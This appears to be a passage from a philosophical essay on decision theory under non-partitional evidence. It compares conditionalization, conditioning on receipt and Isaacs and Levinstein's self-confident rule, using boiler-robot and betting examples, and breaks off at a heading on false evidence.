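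Condition M, which Skyrms used to extend Good's theorem, is too strong for this purpose. It requires the agent's prior, conditional on the agent ending up with credences *p*\*, to equal *p*\*. In state 1, the robot with the lamps ends up with credence 1/2 in low pressure and 1/2 in normal pressure. It has those credences only in state 1, so conditional on its having them, its prior assigns probability 1 to low pressure, not the 1/2 that Condition M requires. The same problem arises whenever an agent's credences leave it unsure whether it has those credences.

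Dorst and colleagues therefore start from a weaker principle, *Simple Trust*. Given that the later credence in *q* will be at least *t*, the present credence in *q* should be at least *t*:

P(*q* | later credence in *q* ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

The robot with the lamps violates this principle. Its later credence in normal pressure will be at least 1/2 in every state, so it gains no information by learning this, and its present credence remains 1/3. The dial case violates the principle too, because the later credence that the position is even reaches 2/3 only when the position is odd. The robot with the unnoticed silence satisfies the principle, because its later credence in a leak is above 0.3 only when there is a leak.

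Simple Trust is still too weak to guarantee that the later credences are good for every decision. Kevin Dorst had conjectured that a version covering conditional probabilities would be enough, but he and his colleagues found a counterexample. In it, three states have present credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet pays 29, −3 and −13 in them respectively. The bet is favourable by all the possible later credences, but its expected value by the present ones is −0.26. A stronger principle, *Total Trust*, is enough. It extends Simple Trust from propositions to any quantity, including the payoff of a bet. Given that the later estimate of a quantity will be at least *t*, the present estimate should be at least *t*. Dorst and colleagues prove that an agent values some credences if and only if it totally trusts them. They also prove that this holds if and only if the agent expects the later estimates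 to be at least as accurate as its own by every measure in a broad class of strictly proper ones. It isn't enough for the agent to expect this by squared error alone, as the lamp example showed.

Their geometrical version is easier to check. If each credence function is a point in space, Total Trust amounts to two requirements. First, the present credences must be a weighted average of the possible later ones. All the possible later credence functions of the robot with the lamps give normal pressure at least 1/2, so no weighted average of them gives it 1/3.

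Second, each possible later credence function must be *modestly informed*, meaning that it is an average of its informed version and the other credence functions that it leaves open. The informed version is what the function would become if the agent learned that these were its credences. The robot with the lamps meets this condition. In state 1, its credences are halfway between certainty of low pressure, which is the informed version, and certainty of normal pressure, which it would have in state 2. The dial has the opposite pattern. If it is circular, so that it has no ends, the prior is an average of the later credences, but the later credences are not modestly informed. With the needle at 40, the robot's credences leave open those it would have at 39 and at 41. Any average that includes those gives some probability to 38 or 42, which the robot has ruled out.

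Whether someone should trust the robot also depends on their own prior. Suppose the robot's owner gives normal pressure a credence of 0.6, and low and high pressure 0.2 each. These credences are an average of the robot's possible later ones. The theorem implies that she should let the robot decide for her, even though, given its own prior, the robot should not look.

### Sure losses and biased inquiry

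A bookmaker can exploit an agent that does not value its own later credences. Before the robot looks at the lamps, the bookmaker offers it a side bet that pays 1.9 if the pressure is not normal and costs 3.1 if it is. The bet's expected value under the robot's prior is about 0.23, so the robot accepts. It then looks, conditionalizes and starts the boiler. If the pressure is normal, it gains 3 from the boiler and loses 3.1 on the bet. Otherwise, it loses 2 from the boiler and gains 1.9 on the bet. Either way, it loses 0.1. Dorst and colleagues prove that someone can arrange such a pair of choices if and only if the agent does not value its later credences.

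This protection covers only options that are the same in every state. According to Dorst and colleagues, Williamson showed that an agent with non-partitional evidence can expect to lose if it buys each of a fixed set of bets at the highest price it is then willing to pay, even in some cases where it values its later credences. Nilanjan Das generalised the result and showed that such an agent can also be forced into a sure loss.

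The robot with the unnoticed silence shows how this works. After it has looked, someone sells it a ticket that pays 1 if there is a leak, at the highest price the robot will accept. If there is a leak, the robot pays 1 and gets 1 back. If there is no leak, it has noticed nothing, so it pays 0.3 and gets nothing. Its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose the robot also accepts a bet before it looks, fair by its prior, in which it pays 0.21 if there is a leak and receives 0.09 if there is not. Together, the two transactions cost the robot 0.21 whether or not there is a leak.

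Dorst and colleagues are inclined to doubt that losses of this kind show irrationality, though they say the matter needs more discussion. A ticket that costs 1 and a ticket that costs 0.3 are different options, so the robot does not face the same choice in both states. But a machine that trades would still lose money if sellers could find out how much it was prepared to pay. Conditioning on receipt would prevent the loss, because the robot would then offer 1 if there was a leak and 0 if there was not. Matthias Hild showed in 1998 that, when evidence may be non-partitional, planning to condition on receipt is the only updating plan that never exposes an agent to a sure loss.

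Non-partitional evidence can also make an inquiry biased. Dorst and colleagues link Salow's work to the principle that an agent's credence should equal its best estimate of its later credence. An agent that violates this principle can choose an inquiry to push its beliefs in a particular direction. Before looking at the lamps, the robot has a credence of 1/3 that the pressure is normal, but it expects a later credence of 1/3 × (1/2 + 1 + 1/2) = 2/3. If it wanted to believe that the pressure was normal, it could look at the lamps just to raise its credence, certain that this would work. Conditioning on receipt makes this impossible, because an agent's credences conditional on the members of a partition, weighted by their probabilities, always average to its present credence.

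However, whether an inquiry is biased does not determine whether it leads to bad decisions. The robot with the unnoticed silence starts with a credence of 0.3 in a leak, and its expected later credence is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. Its inquiry is biased, but by Geanakoplos's theorem it never does worse by looking. When the robot looks at the dial, its credence that the position is even is equally likely to become 1/3 or 2/3, so on average it stays at 1/2. That inquiry is unbiased about whether the position is even, yet the robot loses every bet on it.

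### Can the agent follow the better rule?

An obvious objection is that an agent cannot update on the fact that it received its evidence if it cannot tell what that evidence is. *Externalists* about evidence hold that a rational agent can be in this position. In *Just as Planned*, Zendejas Medina (2023) gives the example of someone about to open her eyes who will either see her hand or be deceived by a demon into thinking that she does. On the usual externalist account, she learns that she has a hand if she sees it, but only that she has an experience as of a hand if she is deceived. Her evidence when she is deceived leaves both possibilities open. Yet conditioning on having received that evidence would make her certain that she was being deceived, even though the deception is perfect.

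Aaron Bronfman raised a version of this objection in 2014, suggesting that we should compare only the ways of updating that the agent can competently carry out. Schoenfield replies that he needs to specify whether he means the agent's actual abilities or its beliefs about them. If he means actual abilities, the agent may have no way of knowing which rule it ought to follow. If he means beliefs, there are odd results. Suppose a mother rationally but wrongly believes that she won't be able to avoid being certain that her child is the best player on the team. She would then be required to be certain of this, even when she can see that the evidence shows the child is mediocre. Schoenfield also points out that the restriction wouldn't restore ordinary conditionalization, since each agent would get its own rule, depending on its limitations.

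Schoenfield's other reply is that accuracy arguments describe an ideal agent, one that processes its information perfectly, however little it has. Conditionalizing already requires such an agent to be certain of everything its evidence entails. Conditioning on receipt adds one operation. After learning P, the agent forms the proposition that it learned P and conditionalizes on that. Schoenfield sees no principled reason why an ideal processor couldn't do this.

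Whether a machine can update on having received its evidence depends on how its software is arranged. In each of the three states, at least one lamp is lit. If a single routine receives the complete list of lit lamps, it can condition on having received a list containing only the left lamp. If each lamp has its own routine, neither routine has the complete list, and the robot needs another component to combine what they receive. The robot that doesn't notice the silence is worse off, because no routine runs without a signal.

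Zendejas Medina accepts that conditioning on receipt is the best plan of its kind, but denies that a rational agent has to carry it out. The plan to believe every truth and no falsehood would be more accurate than any other, yet nobody is irrational for failing to follow it. So arguments that start from the best plan need a principle about which plans an agent must carry out once it has learned some proposition E. One candidate is that the agent must carry out the best plan for the case in which E is true. Another is that it must carry out the best plan for the case in which it has learned E. These plans are the same when evidence is partitional, and Zendejas Medina thinks this is why earlier writers overlooked the difference.

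He argues for the first candidate with an example from poker. A player decides to raise if she has the best hand. She does turn out to have the best hand, but she cannot see the other players' cards, and their behaviour suggests that she is behind. She isn't required to raise, because she hasn't learned that the condition of her plan is met. In the same way, someone can learn E without having learned that she learned E. Zendejas Medina derives his view from two principles:

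1. If what an agent learns rules out no state in which *p* is true, its preferences among plans for *p* stay the same.
2. If its evidence entails *p*, it carries out the plan for *p* that it prefers.

Together these require an agent that learns E to follow its earlier plan for E. They don't require it to follow its plan for having learned E, because when evidence is non-partitional, E may not entail that the agent has learned E. He uses this account of planning to give two new arguments for conditionalization, one based on accuracy and one on practical plans, neither of which assumes partitional evidence.

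On Zendejas Medina's view, the robot in state 1 should carry out its best plan for low or normal pressure, which is to start the boiler. That may well be rational for an agent that has learned only that the pressure is low or normal. But the robot's expected utility before it looks is still −1/3, and an engineer who had to choose its software in advance would have good reason to choose differently. The poker example doesn't remove that reason. Nothing in the player responds to her opponents' hidden cards, so she can't make her bet depend on them, whereas the robot's evidence does change its memory.

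The engineer could leave the robot's credences as they are and program it to start the boiler only when its stored credence in normal pressure is 1. After conditionalizing, that credence is 1/2 in states 1 and 3, and 1 in state 2. With this rule, the robot's expected utility is 1, the same as if it had conditioned on receipt, and it needs no beliefs about its evidence. The externalist objection is therefore stronger against a rule for forming credences than against a rule for choosing acts, at least if the robot reliably applies the rule.

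In state 1, the robot is also unsure of its own credences, much as Jane is about rain. Its credence in normal pressure would be 1 if the pressure were normal, so it thinks this credence is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1. If it were certain that the store held 1/2, it could work out that the pressure was not normal and leave the boiler off.

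## Should the rule use the agent's actual beliefs even when the agent doubts what they are?

The standard rule already uses an agent's actual credences, even if the agent doesn't know what they are. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that a rule should use them both as weights for the possible outcomes and as a fact that rules some of those outcomes out. In the two-lamp case, a chooser that treated the stored credence of 1/2 as a fact about the world would leave the boiler off, even if the robot remained unsure what credence it had stored.

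### Bets that an agent cannot win

Isaacs and Levinstein start from a principle they call *Anti-Futility*. A rational agent choosing between A and B will not choose A if, given her actual decision situation, A must lead to a worse outcome than B.

Jane has credence ½ that it will rain. She is offered a bet that pays $2 if it stays dry and loses her $1 if it rains. The bet has an expected value of 50 cents, so she accepts. It rains and she loses $1, but she has not violated Anti-Futility, because she could have had the same credences, utilities and options on a dry day.

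The second bet is on Jane's own credence in rain. That credence is ½, but she has only credence ½ that it is. She gains $2 if her credence in rain is some other number and loses $1 if it is ½. The expected value is again 50 cents, so she accepts under the standard rule. This time she is bound to lose, because her credence in rain is ½ in every state where she has her actual credences.

Anti-Futility is stronger than the familiar ban on dominated acts, which are worse than some alternative in every possible state. Jane's second bet is not dominated, because she would win it in the states where her credence is different. Under Anti-Futility, those states don't count. The principle therefore conflicts with expected utility maximisation whenever an agent has any doubt about her decision situation, since someone can always offer her a bet that the situation is different from what it actually is,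 at odds she finds attractive.

One might answer that Jane had bad luck twice. She was wrong about her credence just as she was wrong about the rain, and a bet on any falsehood must lose if we hold the falsehood fixed. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the weather can vary while Jane's decision situation stays the same, but her credences can't, because they are part of that situation. This difference is real, but it does not prove that Jane was irrational. Isaacs and Levinstein rest the principle mainly on its appeal, since it would be strange if the same credences that made a bet rational also guaranteed that it would lose.

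They also claim that any theory that obeys Anti-Futility must ignore all possibilities in which the agent's decision situation is not the actual one. That is too strong, because a rule could reject acts that are bound to do worse and otherwise maximise expected utility in the usual way. But such a rule would help very little. Suppose that Jane also wins the second bet if a hundred-sided die lands on 1. She is no longer bound to lose, so she accepts under this rule, and with her actual credences she loses 99 times out of 100. Anyone who objects to the certain loss should also object to this nearly certain one. A rule that ignores the other decision situations avoids both losses.

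### The self-confident rule

Let *c*ₛ, *u*ₛ and *A*ₛ be the credences, utilities and available acts that the agent has in state *s*. Her decision situation in *s* is the triple *d*(*s*) = ⟨*c*ₛ, *u*ₛ, *A*ₛ⟩. If *s* is the actual state, both rules pick an act *a* from *A*ₛ, but they maximise different sums over the possible states *t*:

Standard rule: Σₜ *c*ₛ(*t*) · *u*ₛ(*a*, *t*)

Self-confident rule: Σₜ *c*ₛ(*t* | *D* = *d*(*s*)) · *u*ₛ(*a*, *t*)

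Here *D* = *d*(*s*) is the proposition that the agent's decision situation is the one she has in *s*. For Jane's second bet, the standard sum is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5. The self-confident sum excludes the states in which her credence is not ½, leaving −1, so she declines. Under this rule, she would pay up to $1 for a ticket that paid $1 if her credence in rain was ½. The two rules give the same answer on questions independent of her decision situation.

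These formulas assume act-state independence. Isaacs and Levinstein define self-confident versions of causal and evidential decision theory by making the same substitution of conditional credences in each, so they regard self-confidence as an improvement to both theories rather than a third competitor.

Hal, the robot whose builder cannot make him certain of his own credences, shows who could use such a rule. If she makes his decision function self-confident, he gets the practical benefits of self-knowledge without the knowledge. The boiler robot is in a similar position. Suppose that its credences cover the contents of its own store as well as the leak and the pressure. The two rules then have these expected utilities, judged before the robot looks:

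| | standard rule | self-confident rule |
|---|---|---|
| two lamps | −1/3 | 1 |
| perfect detector, unnoticed silence | −2 | −0.6 |
| the same, with the detector unplugged half the time | −2 | −1.8 |
| pressure dial, betting 1 on odd or even | −1 | 1 |

In the second row, the store holds 0.3 for a leak only when there is no leak, so the credence in a leak conditional on the store holding 0.3 is 0, and the chooser leaves the valve open. In the third row, that conditional credence is about 0.18, still below the threshold of 0.2. With the dial, each needle position produces different credences, so the credences identify the position, and the chooser wins a bet that an agent following the standard rule always loses.

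### Two bets that lose in every state

Doubt about one's own credences can also lead to a sure loss at a single time, with no learning in between. Isaacs and Levinstein suppose that Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 (high) or 0.4 (low), and that she is 50% sure of each. There are four states, depending on the weather and on which credence she has. Her credences in the four states are as follows:

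| | rain, high | rain, low | dry, high | dry, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| when her credence in rain is high | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| when her credence in rain is low | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In every state, someone offers Jane two tickets at 25 cents each. The first pays $1 if it rains and her credence is low. The second pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is high. When her credence is high, the first ticket is worth 30 cents to her and the second 20 cents, so she buys only the first, which can't pay because her credence isn't low. When her credence is low, the values are reversed, so she buys only the second, which can't pay because her credence isn't high.

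The self-confident rule makes the opposite purchases. When Jane's credence is high, the first ticket is worth nothing conditional on that fact, while the second is worth 40 cents. When her credence is low, she buys the first ticket for the same reason. Her gains and losses in cents are then:

| | rain, high | rain, low | dry, high | dry, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard rule | −25 | −25 | −25 | −25 |
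| self-confident rule | −25 | +75 | +75 | −25 |
| buying both tickets in every state | −50 | +50 | +50 | −50 |

An ordinary Dutch book is a fixed set of bets that together lose money in every state. Jane's two tickets do not form one because, as the last row shows, a person who bought both would sometimes make a profit. Nor does Jane ever buy a set of bets that is bound to lose in every state, since John Kemeny and R. S. Lehman proved independently in 1955 that an agent with coherent credences never does so by maximising expected utility. She is offered the same tickets at the same prices in every state, but her purchases vary from state to state, and this variation causes her loss. Isaacs and Levinstein call this a *fixed-option Dutch book*.

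An agent is open to such a book if she fails to trust herself, in the sense of Total Trust from the previous section. When Jane's credence in rain is low, she thinks rain would still be only 40% likely if her credence in it were 60%. When her credence is high, she likewise doubts the low one. Isaacs and Levinstein don't think this attitude is always irrational. Someone who can't tell what her own credences are may have as little reason to rely on them as on a stranger's. On their view, the self-confident rule protects even a person who has good reason to distrust herself.

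Other agents doubt their credences but are not vulnerable to a fixed-option book, meaning that a bookmaker who has to fix his offers in advance cannot guarantee himself a profit from them. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) describes one such agent. She will become certain of heads if a coin lands heads, but her credence in heads will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. After tails, she is unsure what her credence is, like the robot that doesn't notice a silence.

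He can if she has to trade at prices equal to her credences. As with the robot that misses silences, he combines a bet before the toss with tickets on heads that he sells her after the coin lands tails. Those tickets are worthless, but she still prices them at 50 cents. He doesn't need to see the coin, because he can infer from her price how it landed.

But if she knows that she always posts her credence as her price, she can also infer tails when she finds that she has posted 50 cents. Zollman and Dorst conclude that if an agent is known to act reliably on her credences, then in this kind of book either she corrects herself or the bookmaker can exploit her. They think her failure can last only if she believes that the link between her credences and her acts is somewhat unreliable.

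Even when this agent is safe from a fixed-option book, she can violate Anti-Futility. Suppose that after the toss she can take a bet that pays $2 if her credence in heads is not 0.5 and costs $1 if it is. Under the standard rule she always accepts, and she wins after heads and loses after tails, for an expected gain of 50 cents. Under the self-confident rule she would accept only after heads, for an expected gain of $1. So a violation of Anti-Futility can lower her expected gain without being part of a sure loss.

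### Whose credences favour the rule?

Isaacs and Levinstein also argue that someone who follows the standard rule should prefer the self-confident rule, judging by her own beliefs. She has exactly one decision situation in each state, so her possible decision situations form a partition. By Good's theorem, she should expect to choose at least as well with her credences conditional on her actual decision situation as with her present ones.

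Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, calls a decision theory *self-recommending* if an agent who uses it to choose a decision theory finds it among the permissible options. He argues that many alternatives to expected utility theory fail this test, and that the failure counts against them. If Isaacs and Levinstein are right, expected utility theory, the standard rule, also fails the test for some agents who doubt their own credences, so the same objection could be raised against it.

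An extreme example from Dorst and colleagues shows how much such an agent might gain. In each of two possible states, the agent gives credence 0.2 to the true state and 0.8 to the false one. If she bets at even stakes on which state is actual, the standard rule makes her lose every time. But her credence in the true state is 1 conditional on the credences she actually has, so the self-confident rule makes her win every time and is better by either of the credence functions she might have.

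But Isaacs and Levinstein caution in a footnote that Good's theorem is about one particular credence function, such as the one Jane has when her credence in rain is high. The self-confident rule uses Jane's credences, *whatever they are*, and in some states these are the low ones. Judged by her high credences, acting on the low ones in those states may not be a good idea, even conditional on their being hers.

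For example, suppose a ticket costs 50 cents and pays $1 only if it stays dry and Jane also has a low credence in rain. She values the ticket at 20 cents if her credence in rain is high and 30 cents if it is low, so under the standard rule she never buys it. Under the self-confident rule, she buys it when her credence is low, because it is worth 60 cents conditional on her credence being low. Now suppose her credence is in fact high, and she has to choose a rule before she is offered the ticket. By her credences, the self-confident rule has a 30% chance of losing 50 cents and a 20% chance of gaining 50 cents, for an expected loss of 5 cents. She prefers the standard rule, because she would not buy the ticket and so would lose nothing.

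Good's theorem still holds. Judged by Jane's high credences, the best plan for the states in which her credence is low is to use her high credences conditional on being in one of those states. The ticket is then worth 40 cents, and she doesn't buy it. The self-confident rule instead uses her low credences, which are too low about rain, judged by her high credences.

For the argument to work in full, the two sets of credences have to agree about the states in question. This is what the principle known as *New Reflection* requires. As Dorst and colleagues state it, for a person with credences π and an adviser with credences *P*,

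π(· | *P* = ρ) = ρ(· | *P* = ρ)

Under New Reflection, given that an adviser has credences ρ, a person should adopt the credences the adviser would have on learning that fact. Here the adviser is the agent herself, in whatever state she turns out to be in. If New Reflection holds and she doubts only her credences, not her utilities or her acts, then in every decision situation the self-confident rule picks the act that is best by her present credences conditional on that situation. No other rule that takes only the decision situation as input can do better. Jane violates New Reflection because, given that her credence in rain is low, the probability of rain is 0.6 by her high credences and 0.4 by her low ones.

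Dorst and colleagues think New Reflection is too weak to explain when a person should defer to an adviser, because it holds even for the agent who gives 0.8 to the false state. But they have in mind a person who lets the adviser choose by the standard rule. New Reflection is enough when the adviser chooses by the self-confident rule, because that adviser corrects for what its credences reveal.

New Reflection holds between a prior and any credences that come from conditionalizing that prior on true evidence, provided that every state has positive prior probability. Different evidence then always leads to different credences, so the agent's evidence leaves open every state in which it has the same credences. Conditioning its credences on the fact that it has them therefore gives the same result as conditioning the prior on that fact. All four rows of the boiler robot's table satisfy New Reflection,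 even though the evidence is non-partitional in each.

So the argument about Hal is sound if his builder gives him a prior that she shares and he conditionalizes on true evidence. If his credences also drift for no good reason, as a person's might with mood, she can't assume that the self-confident rule is best, because she may expect some of his possible credences to be badly wrong even given that he has them. Doubt about utilities raises a similar problem. If the rule tells Hal to act on whatever utilities he has, he will choose badly by the builder's utilities in the states where he wants something else.

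When acts and states are not independent, Good's theorem no longer applies, so Isaacs and Levinstein appeal to accuracy instead. They argue that an agent should expect her credences conditional on a true proposition to be at least as accurate as her present ones, and that more accurate credences generally lead to better decisions. This argument needs the same caveat, because it also compares a credence function with its conditional version. Greater expected accuracy also doesn't guarantee a better decision. When the robot looked at the two lamps and conditionalized, its expected squared error fell but its decision got worse.

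### Can an agent bet against its own doubts?

Some philosophers would deny that a self-confident agent can doubt her own credences. *Constructivists* define an agent's credences and utilities in terms of her other attitudes, usually her preferences. On the standard definitions, anyone who will bet on a proposition at any odds is certain of it. A self-confident agent will bet at any odds on the correct description of her decision situation. So by those definitions she is certain of that description, and the agents the rule is meant for do not exist.

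On a *realist* view, by contrast, credences and utilities describe beliefs and desires that exist independently of the agent's preferences. Isaacs and Levinstein lean towards realism and think it is at least a good model of some artificial agents. A reinforcement learning system, for instance, may store its expected reward and probabilities explicitly as numbers. They also offer constructivists a representation theorem, which proves that any agent whose attitudes meet certain conditions has credences and utilities of the required kind.

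Their theorem extends one that James Joyce proved for evidential decision theory in 1999. Joyce starts with two rankings of propositions: one by how much the agent prefers them and one by how likely she takes them to be. Isaacs and Levinstein give the agent both rankings in each state and add two main requirements:

1. In the likelihood ranking, the agent's actual decision situation is more likely than a contradiction.
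2. In the preference ranking, any proposition incompatible with her actual decision situation is *null*, meaning roughly that it makes no difference to what she prefers.

Given these requirements and adapted versions of Joyce's axioms, exactly one probability function and, once we fix a scale, exactly one utility function fit the agent in each state. The probabilities match her likelihood ranking, and expected utility conditional on her actual decision situation matches her preferences. Isaacs and Levinstein say that similar adjustments would give a theorem for causal decision theory.

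The theorem shows that a coherent agent can doubt her own credences and still be willing to bet on them at any odds. It also shows how to recover both her doubt and her utilities from her attitudes. But it does not show that a rational agent would follow the self-confident rule, because the second requirement builds the rule into her preferences. It also won't satisfy a constructivist who wants to define credences by preferences alone, because the agent's bets don't reveal how strongly she doubts her own credences. Whatever the odds, she accepts any bet about them that is bound to win and rejects any that is bound to lose.

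The first requirement also rules out some agents. Suppose Jane spreads her doubt evenly over all the real numbers between 0.5 and 0.6. She then gives probability 0 to any exact value, including her actual credence, so the usual formula for conditional probability requires dividing by 0. A digital memory can hold only finitely many contents, so a machine could give each of them a positive probability. It would still have to avoid giving probability 0 to its actual contents.

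### Acting without knowing why

Suppose someone describes a very specific decision situation and offers Jane a bet: she gets a nickel if the situation is hers and dies if it isn't. It is hers, but she is only 1% confident of that. Under the self-confident rule, she accepts the bet and wins the nickel. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that before she collects it, she will probably expect to die and will be unable to explain what made her accept.

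They present this as the most obvious objection to their view. Decision theory is supposed to give guidance from the agent's own point of view. They quote Frank Jackson, who argued that the fact that an act would have the best results is not itself a guide to action, because a guide must in some sense be present to the agent's mind. Jane's actual credences are not present to her mind in that sense, so a rule that depends on what they actually are seems to give her no guidance.

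Isaacs and Levinstein reply that the standard rule has the same defect. Suppose a woman has a high credence in rain but has no idea what her credence is. Under the standard rule, she should take an even-odds bet on rain, but she can't tell that she should. They argue that an agent who is unsure of her decision situation is already acting partly on facts she can't identify, and they see no reason why she shouldn't benefit from doing so. They add that the self-confident rule is sometimes easier to follow. If it gives the same verdict in every decision situation an agent might be in, she can reach that verdict by going through the situations, without knowing which is hers. Their examples are versions of two disputed problems, the Psychopath Button and the medical Newcomb problem.

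The reply shows that neither rule can always guide an agent, but it doesn't show that they guide her equally well. Most people have a rough idea of their credences. Someone who knows that her credence in rain is about 0.7 can tell that the standard rule favours an even-odds bet on rain and forbids her to stake her life for a nickel on the ninth decimal place of that credence. To apply the self-confident rule to the second bet, she would have to know that digit, which she can't.

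Jane's terror also depends on her not knowing which rule she follows. If she knew that she always followed the self-confident rule, she could infer from her own acceptance that she was in the situation described, just as Zollman and Dorst's agent can learn how the coin landed from her own price. Isaacs and Levinstein allow agents to be uncertain of their decision functions too, so Jane may be unable to make this inference. But an agent that knows its own rule and can see what it has chosen can make it, so its terror need not last long.

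The guidance objection therefore counts mainly against the self-confident rule as advice to a person. A person probably couldn't make a choice depend on the ninth decimal place of a credence, however good the results would be. Hal's builder, however, is choosing a program that reads stored numbers, and the program can work even if it doesn't make sense to Hal. Isaacs and Levinstein infer that if self-confidence is good for Hal's decision function, it is good for ours too, but this follows only if our choices can depend on our credences as precisely as his do.

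Available acts are harder to handle, even for a machine. Suppose the boiler robot can shut the valve, leave it open or phone the owner, but is almost certain that the phone line is dead. It thinks a dead line would suggest neglect and make a leak likely, while a working line would suggest good maintenance. It should shut the valve according to its overall credences. In fact the line works, and conditional on this, the robot should leave the valve open. Isaacs and Levinstein describe an abstract case with this structure, in which an agent wrongly believes that one of three options is unavailable, and the self-confident rule takes into account that the option is available.

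But the robot's chooser can't look up whether the phone line works in memory, as it can a credence. It can follow the rule only if something else makes its choice depend on the state of the line. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) considers a constraint that would avoid this difficulty, namely that an agent's options should contain no information the agent is unsure of. Dialling the number might then be an option for the robot, but reaching the owner would not. However, Schwarz finds that this constraint often conflicts with the requirement that options be rich enough to distinguish all the available acts. He proposes a special class of "virtual" options to resolve the conflict. Making the choice depend on credences is not a problem for the boiler robot, because its chooser has to read them even to apply the standard rule.

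## Does the best rule change when the evidence itself is an input?

Whatever the inputs are, the best rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility given their values. Adding the evidence to the inputs can change which act that is, unless the agent's credences already contain everything in the evidence that matters for the decision.

Isaacs and Levinstein take credences, utilities and available acts as inputs, but not evidence. Schoenfield starts from evidence, but her theorem is about which credences to adopt, not which act to choose. Isaacs and Levinstein mention in a footnote that the two approaches are analogous, but don't work out how they compare. The derivations below make that comparison by combining their results with Good's theorem, so they are not theorems from either paper.

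### Comparing rules by their inputs

| | what the chooser reads | probabilities it uses |
|---|---|---|
| standard rule | credences, utilities, acts | the credences |
| self-confident rule | credences, utilities, acts | the credences, given the decision situation |
| conditioning on receipt | evidence, utilities, acts | a prior, given that this evidence arrived |
| designer's rule | whatever the designer connects | the designer's prior, given the inputs |

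The standard rule and the self-confident rule take the same inputs and differ only in how they use them. The other two rules need a stored prior as well as the inputs in the table.

Schoenfield's theorem extends to every choice of input here. Suppose an agent always stands in some relation, such as "has as its total evidence" or "has as its credences", to exactly one item on a list. The most accurate way to set credences in response to the item is then to condition on standing in that relation to it. Neither this result nor its counterpart for acts determines which relation to use or whose prior to start from.

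Adding an input splits each column into narrower ones. By Good's theorem, the best policy for the longer list of inputs is at least as good as the best policy for the shorter one, judged by the same prior. The gain can be zero, as with the poor detector. Wang (2026) proves in *Revelation Control* that the finer input has value if and only if no policy that reads only the coarser input is optimal for the finer one. In an exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), an agent has to guess which of two states holds, and a second independent observation of the same signal has no value once the agent has the first.

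### When the evidence adds nothing

Suppose an agent's credences come from conditionalizing a known prior P on its evidence, P gives every state positive probability, and the evidence is always true. Suppose also that the agent's utilities and available acts are the same in every state. Then the self-confident rule and conditioning on receipt always choose by the same probabilities. The previous section showed that, under these assumptions, conditioning the agent's credences on the fact that it has them gives the same result as conditioning P on that fact. The credences are positive for exactly the states in the evidence set, so they determine what the evidence is. The agent therefore has its actual credences in exactly the states where it has its actual evidence, and both rules in effect condition P on that set of states.

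The argument does not require partitional evidence, which is why both rules had an expected utility of 1 with the two lamps. A chooser that already follows the self-confident rule gains nothing if an engineer also connects it to the evidence.

If utilities or available acts vary as well, the decision situation can contain more information than the evidence. For example, the robot's phone line might work only in well-maintained houses. The self-confident rule would then take a working line into account, while conditioning on receipt would not, unless the robot had noticed that the line worked. The evidence still adds no information once the decision situation is given, but the reverse no longer holds.

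The assumption about the prior also matters. Suppose that states 1 and 2 each have a prior probability of 1/2, and state 3 has a prior probability of 0. The agent's evidence is {1, 2} in state 1 and {1, 2, 3} in state 2, so in both cases it assigns credence 1/2 to each of states 1 and 2. If it has to bet at even stakes on which of the two is actual, a chooser that uses only the credences can't do better than chance. A chooser that also uses the evidence can win every time, because the evidence includes state 3 only when state 2 is actual.

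Evidence can also be redundant when the agent can't recover it from its credences. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, considers an agent that knows how likely each observation is in each state and uses Bayes' rule. He shows that such an agent needs to keep only the credences that result from its observation. If two different observations lead to the same credences, the same acts are best after both. This agent has in effect conditioned on receiving its observation, so even the standard rule is enough. The self-confident rule can help an agent that conditioned on the content of its evidence but ignored how it got that evidence.

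### A store that loses the source

Both forms of redundancy fail if the belief store discards relevant information. Suppose the robot gets its rain forecasts equally often from an airport and a newspaper. It rains 80% of the time when the airport forecasts rain and 40% of the time when the newspaper does. The robot's updating routine ignores the source and sets its credence in rain to the average, 0.6. Its credence that the forecast came from the airport stays at one half, as does its credence that it came from the newspaper. A separate log records the source.

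Someone offers the robot a bet that wins 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't. The robot may decline. Given a forecast of rain, the contributions to expected utility are:

| | airport | newspaper | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A chooser that reads only the credences must make the same choice in both columns. Its best option is to accept, which has an expected value of 0.2. A chooser that also reads the log accepts after an airport forecast and declines after a newspaper forecast, which raises the expected value to 0.3. The self-confident rule doesn't help here because the store has the same contents in both columns, so conditioning on them leaves the credence in rain at 0.6.

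Wang gives a formula for the size of such a gain when there are only two acts. For each value of the coarser input, we add up the advantage of accepting in the cases where accepting is better and, separately, the advantage of declining in the cases where declining is better. The finer input is worth the smaller of these two sums, averaged over the values of the coarser input, because a chooser without it picks the act with the larger sum and gives up the smaller sum. In the example, the sums are 0.3 and 0.1, so the log is worth 0.1.

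An overall probability of 0.6 for rain is correct, because it rains after 60% of the forecasts of rain. In Simeone's terms, the store is *calibrated*, which means that among all the cases in which it gives a certain set of probabilities, the states occur with those frequencies. This is condition M with frequencies in place of present credences, and it also makes acting on the store optimal among policies that read only the store. This guarantee holds only on average, not for each observation. Simeone points out that a predictor that ignores every observation and always gives the overall frequencies is also calibrated.

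The value of the log depends on the decision. If it rained after 65% of the airport's forecasts and 55% of the newspaper's, the stored credence would still be 0.6, but the robot should accept the bet after either, so the log would be worthless. Suppose instead that the original figures hold and the robot can buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Whatever the log shows, the robot should buy the ticket at any price below 0.4 and decline it at any price above 0.8, so the log again adds nothing. The log is most valuable at a price of 0.6, where buying and declining have the same expected value based on the credence alone.

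A store that is good enough for one decision may therefore be too coarse for the next. Wang similarly argues that, in a sequence of choices, a summary can support the right act now but leave out a distinction that matters once the agent has acted. In his experiments on training two language models, a controller uses a summary of a training run to decide whether to run a longer trial before choosing how to continue. He found evidence that a second number in the summary could change the best decision for Qwen2.5-7B. For Mistral-7B, his results were consistent with a single number being enough, at least among the controllers he tested.

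### False evidence

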